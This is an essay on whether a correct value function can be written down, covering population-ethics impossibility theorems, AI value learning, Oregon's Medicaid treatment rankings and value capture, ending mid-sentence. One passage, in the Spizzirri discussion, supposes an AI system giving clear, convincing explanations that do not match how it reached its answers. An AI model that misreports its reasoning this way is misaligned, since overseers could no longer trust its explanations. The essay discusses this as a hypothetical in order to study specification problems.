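One way to test whether an answer expresses a value is to see if people keep it once they see the alternative. Christopher Hsee (1998) asked people what they would pay for a set of dishes. One set had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus 16 more, of which 9 were broken. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger, while people who saw both offered slightly more for the larger. The preference for less disappeared once people could compare the sets, so we don't need to assume that they value unbroken sets to explain it. The offers for the birds also came from separate groups, so they may well be the same kind of mistake. The judgement about Jen's life passes this test, though the ratings of her total happiness are still impossible to defend.

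People's choices don't always agree with their own principles. After comparing the miserable populations, most people told Caviola and colleagues that it is bad to create unhappy people, even if those people suffer less than the average, though their choices had implied the opposite. About a third contradicted themselves, favouring the better average in the examples but the better total in the abstract.

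When two judgements conflict, we still have to decide which one to give up. People told to reflect gave more weight to totals, which suggests that averaging is the mistake. But the effect was modest, and it wasn't statistically significant for the unhappy populations taken separately. Reflection might also have worked just by getting people to multiply. Caviola and colleagues point out that in many of their examples the average was easier to see than the total, and that people answering quickly might favour totals if the total were easier to see. Repeating the experiment with the totals stated and the averages left out would help to settle this.

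An evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* proposes a more demanding kind of reflection, in which people learn about the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion and we see whether they still prefer the same populations. Philosophers have in effect been doing this for forty years. Most have rejected the average view, partly because it implies that we can improve a world of extreme suffering by adding people who suffer slightly less. Yet many still can't accept the Repugnant Conclusion. This is some reason to treat the preference for adding miserable people as a mistake and to take the resistance to vast populations of barely good lives more seriously, though philosophers have theories to defend and may not be typical.

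The value of variety is worth testing in the same way. We could show people Homogeneity and Variety and ask which is better and how much wellbeing each world contains. If they say Homogeneity contains less, even after we tell them it contains more, they are probably subtracting for boredom, as Lammens suspected. If they get the totals right, understand that nobody in Homogeneity minds being a copy, and still choose Variety, it will be much harder to call their choice a mistake.

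## Can a correct value function be written down?

Even people who reflect carefully may never agree about Homogeneity or the Repugnant Conclusion. Philosophers who propose value functions usually hope that one such function could still be correct. That hope combines four claims: a correct value function exists, people could discover it, they could state it precisely, and it would be safe to *maximise* (always choosing whatever scores highest).

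Some of these claims could be true while others are false. If the total view is correct, a correct value function exists and can be written on one line. But we might never be sure that the view is correct, and we would need an exact account of wellbeing to state the function fully. Even then, someone who maximised it using slightly wrong estimates of people's wellbeing might do a great deal of harm.

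### Conditions that cannot all hold

Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems about ranking populations. Each gives a list of conditions that seem hard to deny, and shows that no ranking satisfies them all. One of the simpler theorems has four:

1. *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two populations are the same size, the first is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
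2. *Dominance Addition*: if everyone becomes better off and we also add people with good lives, the result is at least as good as before.
3. *Inequality Aversion*: take any number of people at a high level of wellbeing. If there are enough other people at a low level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at any given level in between.
4. *Quality*: some population of wonderful lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.

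Suppose the population in the fourth condition is 10 billion people at 100. If we raise them all to 101 and add an enormous number of people at 1, Dominance Addition implies that the result is at least as good. If we added enough people, Inequality Aversion implies that it would be at least as good for everyone to be at 2. Egalitarian Dominance implies that it would be better still for everyone to be at 3. So an enormous population at 3 is better than 10 billion people at 100, which contradicts Quality if lives at 3 are barely worth living.

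Total utilitarians reject Quality and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Average and critical-level theorists reject Dominance Addition. Lexical views reject Inequality Aversion, because no number of small gains could make up for losing the wonderful lives. Larry Temkin questions whether "better than" is transitive. If it isn't, no value function can be correct, because "greater than" is always transitive for numbers.

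People who believe in incomparability can also block the proof by weakening "at least as good as" to "not worse than", which isn't transitive, as the legal and musical careers showed.

Small repairs like these don't always work, because Arrhenius also proved theorems with weaker conditions. One of these conditions allows that adding good lives can make a world worse, and requires only that adding them is never worse than adding some particular number of terrible lives.

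A correct value function could exist despite these theorems. The total view, for example, is consistent and might be true. But if any value function is correct, at least one condition that most people find compelling is false, and we have no agreed way to tell which. The theorems therefore cast more doubt on whether we could know the correct function than on whether one exists.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that AI systems and rigid bureaucracies that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single exact objective. They could instead use a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked, or assign probabilities to several complete rankings. Impossibility theorems set a minimum for how uncertain we have to be. Every complete ranking violates at least one of Arrhenius's four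 conditions, so the probabilities that each condition is false must add up to at least 1. Someone who is equally confident in all four can't be more than 75% confident in any of them.

This only helps if the uncertainty affects what the system does. If the system maximises the average of several value functions, weighted by their probabilities, that average is itself a value function and must violate one of the conditions too. The uncertainty helps more if it leads the system to ask people for guidance, or to avoid options that are unacceptable under some of the rankings.

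### Are there any correct weights?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses Isaiah Berlin's pluralism to argue more directly against the existence of a correct function. The target is any attempt to make an AI system act on human values by giving it a fixed representation of them. The part of the argument that concerns pluralism goes roughly like this:

1. Liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure.
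2. A value function ranks every pair of outcomes, which requires a common measure.
3. So no consistent value function can represent human values completely.

The second premise is wrong if a common measure means a shared unit that exists before we make any comparisons. Debreu's theorem lets us construct the units from judgements about which outcomes are equally good. Spizzirri needs the stronger claim that some outcomes are incomparable to reach the conclusion, and Berlin's influence is not enough to establish that claim.

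If some outcomes are incomparable, we could use a set of weightings instead of a single function. Spizzirri agrees this is an improvement but argues that it only postpones the problem, because the system still has to pick one option when it acts. It must either use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily and so give up the claim to be following human values, or ask a person every time.

But choosing arbitrarily between options that our values don't rank is compatible with those values. Someone who becomes a lawyer rather than a musician, when neither career was better, has not betrayed their love of music or shown that security always mattered more to them. The set of weightings still rules out every option that is worse than some alternative on all of them. Whoever designs the system decides how it breaks millions of ties, which is a political worry, but a fair procedure for breaking them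 could address it.

Spizzirri also argues that a value function can go out of date. Suppose developers train an AI system to be "transparent", meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later the system can give clear and convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. The original instruction doesn't settle whether such a system is transparent. Similarly, "consent" becomes less clear when people approve whatever an assistant suggests because they have come to trust it.

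These examples show how hard it is to state values precisely. But people could tell a clear explanation from an honest one long before AI, so a more careful instruction might have covered the case. Spizzirri also limits the conclusion to "closed" specifications, which nobody revises in response to what happens, and doesn't claim to have proved that they must all fail. This more modest position is plausible and gives a reason to keep revising a value function, but someone who thinks a correct one exists can agree with it.

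### Learning values from choices

If people can't state their values, perhaps we can infer them from their choices. A common method is to ask someone which of two options they prefer in a particular case, and repeat this many times. A computer then finds the value function that best fits the answers. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines what this method misses when one person has several basic values.

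In their model, a person has several weighted *priorities*. Each priority ranks *decision rules*, which are policies that cover every case. To answer a question about one case, the person works out how strongly each priority supports each of two options. The model keeps a separate total of the support for each option. If both totals are low, the person is indifferent, as they might be about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are high and close together, the person is conflicted, as they might be when the trolley threatens either their mother or 1,000 strangers.

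Flanigan and Si prove that the usual method is correct when people are never indecisive and what a priority supports in one case never depends on what happens in others. The second condition is a kind of separability, and a concern for equality violates it. Suppose a rule must give each of two goods to either Ann or Ben. The person answering the questions cares mostly about equality, but is related to Ann and gives a little weight to family.

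| Rule | Equality (weight 0.9) | Family (weight 0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to Ann | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both goods to Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now we ask who should get the first good. Equality favours Ann if the second good is going to Ben, and favours Ben by the same amount if it is going to Ann. The question doesn't specify who gets the second good, so these two considerations cancel out and the person answers "Ann" because of the family connection. They give the same answer about the second good. The computer's result is that Ann should get both, which has a value of 0.1, compared with 0.95 for sharing.

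More questions of this kind wouldn't help. According to Flanigan and Si's theorem, the answers would fit someone who cares only about family just as well, so nobody could use the answers to work out the weight on equality.

A person who thinks Ann should get 55% of the goods causes a similar mistake. Giving both goods to Ben would be further from that target than giving both to Ann, so the person favors Ann each time, and the computer gives Ann everything.

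The theorem assumes that people give equal consideration to all the ways the other cases might go. In practice, someone might assume that the other good will go to Ben, or ask who will get it. We could avoid this problem by asking about whole rules, such as whether Ann and Ben should get one good each or Ann should get both. But with 20 goods there are more than a million rules, so we would need some idea of what the person cares about before we could choose the right questions.

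Flanigan and Si also consider what happens when people have to answer questions they can't decide. They found signs of indecision in 18 of 20 transcripts of interviews about who should receive a kidney. They then simulated people whose values were weighted sums of five features. When these simulated people were undecided, they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured whichever candidate was most like themselves. The errors in the estimated weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Choices based on these weights lost at most 2.6% of the available value on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst case.

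As a remedy, they test letting people say "I can't decide." This answer is useful because it indicates that the considerations on each side are nearly balanced, or that neither matters much. In one simulation with 100 questions, the error in the weights was 0.014 when the computer used these answers and 0.34 when it discarded them, out of a maximum of 2. When people always chose, with only the sort of random noise that the computer was programmed to allow for, the error was 0.16. Real people might do worse than the simulated ones, since they could say "I can't decide" to avoid thinking.

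This remedy wouldn't reveal the concern for equality between Ann and Ben. For priorities like that, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe what they care about, turning the descriptions into formulas, and using choices to estimate the weights. That seems sensible, but it brings back the problem of stating values correctly. The weight on a concern like equality would still have to come from questions about whole rules.

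### Leaving something out

A person who describes their values from memory may forget one. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a powerful mind that has almost all human values but not boredom. It finds the best experience and replays it until the end of time. A second values the feeling of discovery or of love, but not real discoveries or real lovers, so it produces only the feelings. A third makes real discoveries, but no conscious being exists to enjoy them. Yudkowsky concludes that value is fragile because the loss of one component can make the future worthless.

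Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not value variety, even though trying new things is useful up to a point. An efficient mind would try new options until it found a very good one, then repeat it. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution, and we shouldn't expect other minds to share it.

That answer seems right, but the boredom example will convince only people who already value variety. The mind that replays one experience has created something very like Homogeneity, and someone who ranks Homogeneity above Variety won't think much has been lost. The example with no conscious beings should convince nearly everyone.

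Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that leaving out a component is not a small error. A face without a nose doesn't look much like a face, but we wouldn't conclude that faces are fragile. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, while computers that learn from photographs almost never do. People trying to write down human values can likewise forget boredom, but a system that learns from many examples might not. Grace adds that people's values already differ somewhat, and that a future shaped by another person's values needn't be a disaster.

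A simple example suggests that both are partly right. Suppose the value of a future is its happiness multiplied by its variety, and we have 10 units of resources to divide between the two.

| What someone maximises | Happiness | Variety | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness × variety (correct) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Happiness^1.1 × variety^0.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 24.75 |
| Happiness alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
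| 0.51 × happiness + 0.49 × variety | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The second row has a small error of the kind Grace has in mind, which loses only 1% of the value. The third row is Yudkowsky's example. The last row is more surprising because it gives both components almost equal weight, and its only mistake is adding them instead of multiplying them.

 That function would rank many ordinary options sensibly, as Winterfeldt and Fischer would expect, but the option that scores highest on it is worthless.

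Learning from examples doesn't fully protect against this. The examples mostly come from ordinary cases, while maximising picks out extreme ones. A program that draws realistic faces, for example, produces typical faces rather than searching for the most face-like image possible. A value function can therefore be good enough for comparing ordinary options but still be unsafe to maximise.

### Multiplying the components

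In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the value of the future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their simplest model, each factor independently gets a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. With five factors, the average value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others has a value of about 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them has a value of about 0.48.

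We can see how much depends on multiplying by asking how many futures are at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile:

| How the five scores combine | Share of futures at least half as good |
|---|---|
| Average of independent scores | 69% |
| Product of independent scores | 1.5% |
| Product when all five scores are always equal | 13% |

Most futures do fairly well if value is an average of the scores, but hardly any do if it is a product, because one low score makes the whole product low. This result also depends on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to get one factor right may well get the others right too, which would make good futures much more common, as the last row shows. The range of scores matters as well. If every score fell between 0.8 and 1, the product could never be below 0.33 and would average 0.59.

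Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the model with wealth, which seems to depend on many factors multiplied together. This is weak evidence because it concerns what causes wealth, not what makes a future good. Their other comparison is more relevant. Someone with good friends, a good job and severe depression may have a life much closer to the average than to the best. This suggests the components of wellbeing interact, but not that a zero on one would make the rest worthless.

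The model also implies preferences between gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill define one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than the second for certain. A future that scores 0.7 on all five factors has a value of about 0.17. A 40% chance of a future worth 0.48, with extinction otherwise, has an expected value of about 0.19. Someone who accepts the product as a measure of value must therefore prefer the gamble. Many people would refuse it, though they could still accept the product as a way of ranking futures when no risk is involved.

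### How narrow is the target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument doesn't rely on this model. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve a value of 1, and call a future *mostly great* if its value is above 0.5. Their test case is a *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system, without war and with very little animal suffering. They argue that few plausible value functions would put this future above 0.5, even though it sounds mostly great.

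Suppose value rises in proportion to the resources put to good use, as it roughly does on the total view. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Filling every reachable galaxy might not be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. They mention a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is some evidence about human experiences now, but a civilisation that could easily produce the best experiences might produce many of them without aiming at the best possible future.

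A ceiling on value may not make the target wider if it applies to the whole universe. If the universe contains vast numbers of aliens, humanity can change the total value only slightly. A short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so the value of what humanity does is again nearly proportional to the resources it uses. To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference that humanity makes, and has to be low enough for humanity to get close to it.

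It then matters whether we apply the ceiling to good and bad things separately or subtract the bad from the good first. We can use the earlier function φ(x) = x/(x + 1) to compare two futures:

| Method | 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 5 units of good, none of bad |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | φ(10) − φ(1) = 0.41 | φ(5) = 0.83 |
| Subtract first | φ(9) = 0.90 | φ(5) = 0.83 |

The separate method gives a small amount of suffering a lot of weight. Suppose the common-sense utopia gets halfway to the ceiling, and an equal amount of bad would get halfway to an equally distant floor. Then a civilisation that filled every star system within reach would lose half its value if one star system's worth of what it created was bad.

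If we subtract the bad from the good first, mostly great futures are fairly easy to reach. But Moorhouse and MacAskill find this method implausible because, if a million galaxies of good exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of bad, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the target is probably narrow, since only one of the types of value function they consider makes it wide. But a type isn't unlikely just because their classification contains many others. They admit that it seems bizarre to prefer a slim chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of an extraordinarily good one. This intuition is evidence for a low ceiling, and they may give it too little weight. They also consider only complete rankings. For someone with a set of weightings,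 there may be no answer to whether the common-sense utopia is worth half as much as the best future.

A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the target's narrowness by asking how often a future would be mostly great if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. Still, their analysis is a good reason to be careful about maximising. Two people could agree about everything that is good or bad in a future, and even about the curve, but value that future at 0.41 and 0.90 because they subtract at different points in the calculation.

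### Averaging several value functions

Someone who can't choose between these functions might average them, as a system with Eckersley's uncertain objective could. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who gives equal credence to three functions. One has no limits and values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001. The other two have a ceiling and value it at 0.8, and one of them also has a floor. The average is about 0.53, so the person should prefer the common-sense utopia to an even chance of the best future or extinction.

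This calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three functions. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the function without limits, this made the best feasible future look vastly better. If we still count that future as 1, everything of a familiar size shrinks to less than a billionth of its former value. The function would lose nearly all its influence over ordinary choices because of a discovery about galaxies, which is absurd.

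Other ways of putting the functions on a common scale can reverse the decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option, with a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, with a riskier one that has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. The method above strongly favours the safe option, while another method they find plausible strongly favours the risky one. If we are uncertain which value function is correct, we need a common scale for comparing theories as well as values.

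### Working out values by living

Cosmos Institute thinks the whole project is mistaken, because people discover what is worth wanting by living, arguing and changing their minds. Knowledge about good lives is scattered among artisans, traders, families and communities, and much of it exists only in what they do, so no theorist could collect it and put it in a formula. Its essay also uses Karl Popper's argument that we can't anticipate today what we will only know tomorrow. To rank possible futures, a theorist has to make assumptions about what people who haven't lived yet will come to value.

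This is a strong objection to the claim that anyone could write down a complete and final value function now, but it doesn't show that no correct function exists. If people can discover which lives are good, there is presumably something for them to discover. Popper's argument is about prediction, and a value function can specify how good a future would be without predicting anything. The theorist may still lack the concepts to describe the best futures, just as someone in the Middle Ages could not have listed the pleasures of cinema.

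The point about scattered knowledge is also compatible with a value function. A utilitarian can believe that people flourish most when they run their own lives, and support freedom for that reason. The function would then be a standard for judging institutions, and nobody would have to use it to plan other people's lives.

Cosmos Institute also complains that MacAskill built the Saturation View to fit his own intuitions, so it will deliver the results he wants. But the view implied that extra suffering can come to count for very little and that a uniform hell can be better than a varied one, and MacAskill had to treat both implications as problems. Because the view was precise, its critics could calculate what it implied in cases its inventors had not been trying to fit, which made it much easier to test than a vaguer belief that variety matters.

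A commenter on the essay makes a similar point, preferring to make predictions and find out where they conflict with reality. Popper himself thought science progresses when people propose bold theories and try to refute them. Moral theories are harder to test than scientific ones, since our only evidence may be further judgements, but we can still propose a value function and revise it when it fails.

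We also can't avoid comparing futures. The essay accepts that some are much better than others, and anyone who acts on such a comparison relies on some view about what makes them better. Mill's experiments in living also need a provisional idea of success, or nobody could tell which had gone well. A community that tries a new way of life might score it for health, friendship and liberty, then find that its members are lonely in a way the scores missed. It would have learned this partly from living that way and partly from having written down what it expected, and it could then add a component or change how the components combine.

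## How do mathematical models of morality affect moral judgement?

When a community scores itself for health, friendship and liberty, the scores can change what its members notice, conclude and want. Members may overlook problems that the scores don't measure, or choose a policy that nobody would otherwise have chosen because it has the highest total. They may also start trying to raise the friendship score instead of making friends. Any of these changes could be an improvement, so we have to look at what happens when people use such models.

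### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Seven-year-old Coby Howard died of leukaemia while his family was trying to raise money for a bone marrow transplant. Meanwhile, many poor Oregonians had no insurance. The state decided to cover more people and stay within its budget by dropping the least important treatments. John Kitzhaber, the doctor and politician behind the plan, says in *Prioritising health services in an era of limits* that the plan's objective was health itself, not access to health care or lower costs.

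Two members of staff describe what followed in DiPrete and Coffman's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*. A new commission asked hundreds of specialists how well each treatment worked, and surveyed 1,001 Oregonians about how badly problems such as hearing loss or shortness of breath would affect a person's health. It then ranked treatments by a formula, which went roughly like this:

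Priority = (cost with treatment − cost without) ÷ (years of benefit × gain in quality of life)

Quality of life runs from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health, and one *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, equals a year in perfect health. Treatments that cost less per QALY rank higher.

The draft list of 1990 caused an outcry. The physician David Hadorn published some of the figures in 1991:

| Treatment | Gain in quality | Years | Cost | Cost per QALY |
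|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $118 |
| Splints for a painful jaw | 0.16 | 5 | $99 | $123 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $123 |

The list put capping a tooth next to surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and the woman can die. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) called the list "ridiculous on its face", because thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked far above cystic fibrosis.

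The commission abandoned the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories. It then ranked the categories, starting with treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery, followed by maternity care. Effectiveness and cost mattered only within a category. Finally, the commissioners moved some treatments up or down "by hand".

The formula did include the importance of treating a condition, so DiPrete and Coffman aren't quite right to say the lesson was that such a formula can measure only the cost of remedying it. The formula gave the surgery about 34 QALYs and the tooth about a third of one. But $4,015 pays for 105 caps, which also add up to about 34 QALYs, so the formula implied that capping 105 teeth is as good as saving one woman's life. People who object to adding up small benefits in the case of Jones and the television viewers should object here for the same reason.

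Hadorn similarly concluded that cost-effectiveness conflicts with the *rule of rescue*, our sense that we must save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. Others blamed poor data, and *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) adds a reason to suspect the data. In an earlier survey, people rated life with a pea-sized cyst on the hand at 92, where 100 is perfect health and 0 is as bad as death. By that rating, about twelve such cysts would be as bad as a death. The figure of 0.08 for a tooth looks similarly exaggerated. If the true figure were 0.008, a cap would cost about $1,190 per QALY and rank far below the surgery.

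Better data might therefore have prevented the scandal, but it wouldn't have settled the disagreement about adding up value, because capping 1,050 teeth would still add up to as much value as saving one life.

Baron and Ubel also found that people object to rankings based on their own answers. They asked 70 people to rate 16 treatments while taking cost into account, then showed them the resulting list with the costs. Forty-seven wanted to change it, and they tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up, though the tendency was weak, with average correlations of about 0.1. Baron and Ubel attribute this to people attending to the most prominent feature of a list, the benefit to each patient, and neglecting the cost. If so, the Oregon commissioners might have disliked even a list that reflected their values perfectly. But if people's preferences change between rating and ranking,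 we can't tell from that alone which answer to trust. Perhaps people only realize what they care about when they see the results.

The federal government had a different objection. In 1992 it refused to approve the plan on the grounds that it conflicted with the law against disability discrimination. If a year with some disability counts as 0.7, ten more years of life are worth 7 QALYs to a person with that disability and 10 to someone in perfect health. The commission had to remove the survey results. DiPrete and Coffman report that the commissioners then relied more on their own judgement, which brought many of the public's values back into the list. The list still depended on value judgements, but they were harder to check without the numbers. The argument continues. In 2024, testimony to the Oregon Legislature supported a bill to ban the use of QALYs in the list.

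Oregon later went back to a formula. In 2006 the commission gave each treatment a score:

Score = category weight × (sum of five impacts) × effectiveness × need for medical services

The impacts include suffering, lost years of healthy life and effects on other people. Category weights run from 100 for maternity care to 1 for inconsequential care, and cost only breaks ties. The formula adds where one harm can make up for the absence of another and multiplies where it can't, so a treatment that doesn't work scores zero however terrible the disease is. The commissioners seem to have learned to choose a different formula rather than stop using one.

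### Does calculating make people selfish?

In Oregon, the commissioners noticed that something was wrong with the calculated result and overruled it. Some psychologists worry that calculating makes people less likely to notice such problems. *The social and ethical consequences of a calculative mindset* (Wang, Zhong and Murnighan, 2014) reports five experiments on this. In the first, some students read a tutorial on calculating the value of investments and others read about the history of the industrial revolution. Each student then received $10 and could share any amount with a stranger. Those who had read the tutorial were more than three times as likely to keep all of it.

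According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Number Crunching May Make People More Selfish* (2014), students in another experiment could earn more by lying to another player, and those who had done calculations lied twice as often. Ordinary maths problems from a graduate admissions test had similar effects, so the talk of investments can't be the whole explanation. Looking at photographs of families beforehand seemed to reduce selfishness slightly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

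These effects are large for such small interventions, which is a reason to be cautious. A well-known study from the same period found that people give more when they have to decide quickly, which also suggested that deliberation makes us selfish. FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* lists three attempts to repeat that study, all of which failed.

A more recent experiment tested the calculative mindset itself, though it isn't a replication. In *Why Prioritize Personal Gain Over Principles?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 142 people wrote in support of calculating the value of one's relationships, while 156 others wrote about the city of Hangzhou. Everyone then imagined that a colleague offered them a better seat on a training course, to someone else's disadvantage. The first group was more willing to accept (5.02 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale). However, nobody had to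 calculate anything. The first group had just written a defence of treating people as sources of benefit, and may have applied the same attitude to the offer.

Even if the 2014 results are sound, they don't show that *moral* models make people selfish. If each extra dollar is worth less to people the more they have, a utilitarian with $10 to divide between two similar people should split it equally. For example, if the value to each person is the square root of the dollars they receive, an equal split is worth √5 + √5, or about 4.5, while keeping everything is worth √10, or about 3.2. The students who kept the $10 weren't applying a formula that counted the stranger. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* points out that egoists and utilitarians both weigh harms against benefits, but egoists count only their own. A more useful experiment would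 have people work through a calculation that gives everyone equal weight, and test whether they then share more or less.

### When the measure replaces the value

Numbers can also change people's values over a longer period. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens (1998) use *commensuration* to mean turning different qualities into a common metric, so that a difference in kind becomes a difference in amount. In their view, people create this metric, often with a great deal of work, rather than discover it. Commensuration simplifies decisions by making some information easy to compare and letting people ignore the rest.

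Espeland studied a plan for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the Yavapai people's reservation. Analysts built a decision model that included the Yavapai's interests alongside water supply and flood control, and Espeland thinks this helped defeat the dam. But the Yavapai regarded the land as part of who they were, and did not accept that it could be traded against other goods. The analysts counted their loss but misdescribed it. That may have been better than not counting it, but the Yavapai understandably resented it, as people do when someone puts a price on a child's life.

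In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a simplified version, usually a number, of someone's rich and subtle values can take over their reasoning, which he calls *value capture*. For example, a person might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps, or a scholar who wanted to understand something might end up wanting citations.

Incentives can't fully explain value capture. A scholar who chases citations only to get promoted will stop once they have the promotion, but one who has come to see citations as success itself will carry on. Nguyen thinks metrics appeal to us because they are clear and let us compare ourselves with others. But institutions design them to work for many people, so they are unlikely to fit any one person's life very well.

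Espeland's research with Michael Sauder on law school rankings is some of the best evidence. American law schools had different aims, so before the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants had more reason to ask which one suited them. The rankings put every school on one scale, and many applicants came to treat a higher rank as simply better. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, which raise a school's rank. Some of this is a response to ordinary incentives, because employers care about rankings too. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an applicant has changed their values or is just being prudent.

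Not every change of this kind is a loss. Someone who starts walking to raise their step count may discover that they love walking. Value capture is bad when people can no longer use their original values to correct the metric. The Oregon commissioners could still do this, since they rejected the list after comparing it with their own judgement.

Something like value capture may also happen to a field of research. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about making AI systems act on human values. They found that 90% of the papers treat values as measurable, but 79% never define or describe what they mean by values. In 82%, people's preferences stand in for their values. These preferences usually come from a person or another AI system picking the better of two responses. Some form of utility maximisation appears in 87% of the papers,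 meaning that a system learns to score as highly as possible on a function fitted to the preferences.

These results are partly due to how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. They started with four influential papers on training AI systems from human feedback and selected from 576 papers that cite them. As they acknowledge, utility maximisation is built into that method. Some of their categories were also hard to apply. Two readers agreed 89% of the time about whether a paper treats values as measurable, but only 54% of the time about whether it is monist or pluralist. The sample ends in 2024, so it may not describe current work.

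Training a system to maximise preferences does not commit anyone to the belief that values are monist and unchanging, though Smart and colleagues also argue that it does. A pluralist can have a value function, as the weighted sum for the two towns showed, and can update it when their values change. Substituting preferences for values is more worrying. When most of a field measures values by asking which of two responses is better, researchers may stop noticing values that such questions miss, like the concern for equality between Ann and Ben.

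### What arithmetic can correct

Most of the examples so far concern models that leave something out, but arithmetic can also reveal what people overlook. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 life-saving measures in the United States, from cancer screening to pollution controls. They estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would save about 60,000 more lives a year, though the exact number depends on uncertain estimates. Those people had gone unnoticed because nobody had compared the measures, not because anyone had decided that they mattered less.

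Oregon's earlier policy had a similar fault. A state that controls costs by leaving poor people uninsured gives their treatment no weight, and never has to publish a list that shows this. DiPrete and Coffman report that by 2007 the new plan had covered over 1.5 million people. The list was only partly responsible, since the treatments above the cut-off cost about 90% as much as funding everything. Still, the absurd ranking of ectopic pregnancy was written down, so people could object to it.

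Derek Parfit gives purer examples in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in "moral mathematics". In one, a hundred miners are trapped by rising water. Four people can save them by standing on a platform that works a lift. You could be the fourth, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself while a fifth person takes your place on the platform. If you credit yourself with a quarter of the hundred lives, staying seems better, by 25 to 10. But 110 people live if you leave, and only 100 if you stay. The mistake is to count your share of the lives the group saves instead of the difference your choice makes to the total.

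Another mistake is to ignore effects because they are tiny. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that turns up the current for every victim by a thousandth of the full amount. The victims end up in agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Suppose the agony is worth −1,000 to each victim, and each press makes each victim's pain worse by 1. Each torturer then does 1,000 units of harm, as much as someone who inflicts the full agony on one person. If we round each effect down to zero, we have to conclude that nobody harmed the thousand people in agony.

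This calculation assumes that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. Parfit thought it could, but he also suggested that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. So the arithmetic doesn't establish exactly why each torturer acts wrongly. It does show that we can't consistently believe all three of the claims that only noticeable harms matter, that each act should be judged by its own effects, and that the torturers act wrongly.

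Accepting Parfit's sums does not commit anyone to accepting Oregon's. Parfit's tiny increases in current fall on the same victims and add up to agony for each of them, whereas the benefits of 105 capped teeth go to 105 people, none of whom gains anything like a life. Scanlon could add up the increases in current and still refuse to add up the dental benefits. Anyone who believes in totals needs a separate argument for adding across people, such as Harsanyi's.

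### What can a fitted formula prove?

In his examples, Parfit starts from premises and works out what follows. Philosophers also do the reverse, starting with the verdicts they want and looking for a formula that produces them. MacAskill acknowledges this in Forethought's draft, saying that, by default, we can think of the map of experiences and the distances on it as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want" (an axiology is a ranking of outcomes by value).

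If so, the fact that the Saturation View avoids the Repugnant Conclusion is no evidence that the view is true, because he chose the structures partly to avoid it. But it does prove that the judgements the view was built to fit are consistent with each other. One working example, however artificial, is enough to show that a complete ranking can value variety while avoiding both the Repugnant Conclusion and fanaticism.

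Fitting a formula to some judgements doesn't tell us what to think about others. Suppose we feel sure that ten copies of an excellent life are worth five times as much as one. At least two simple formulas fit:

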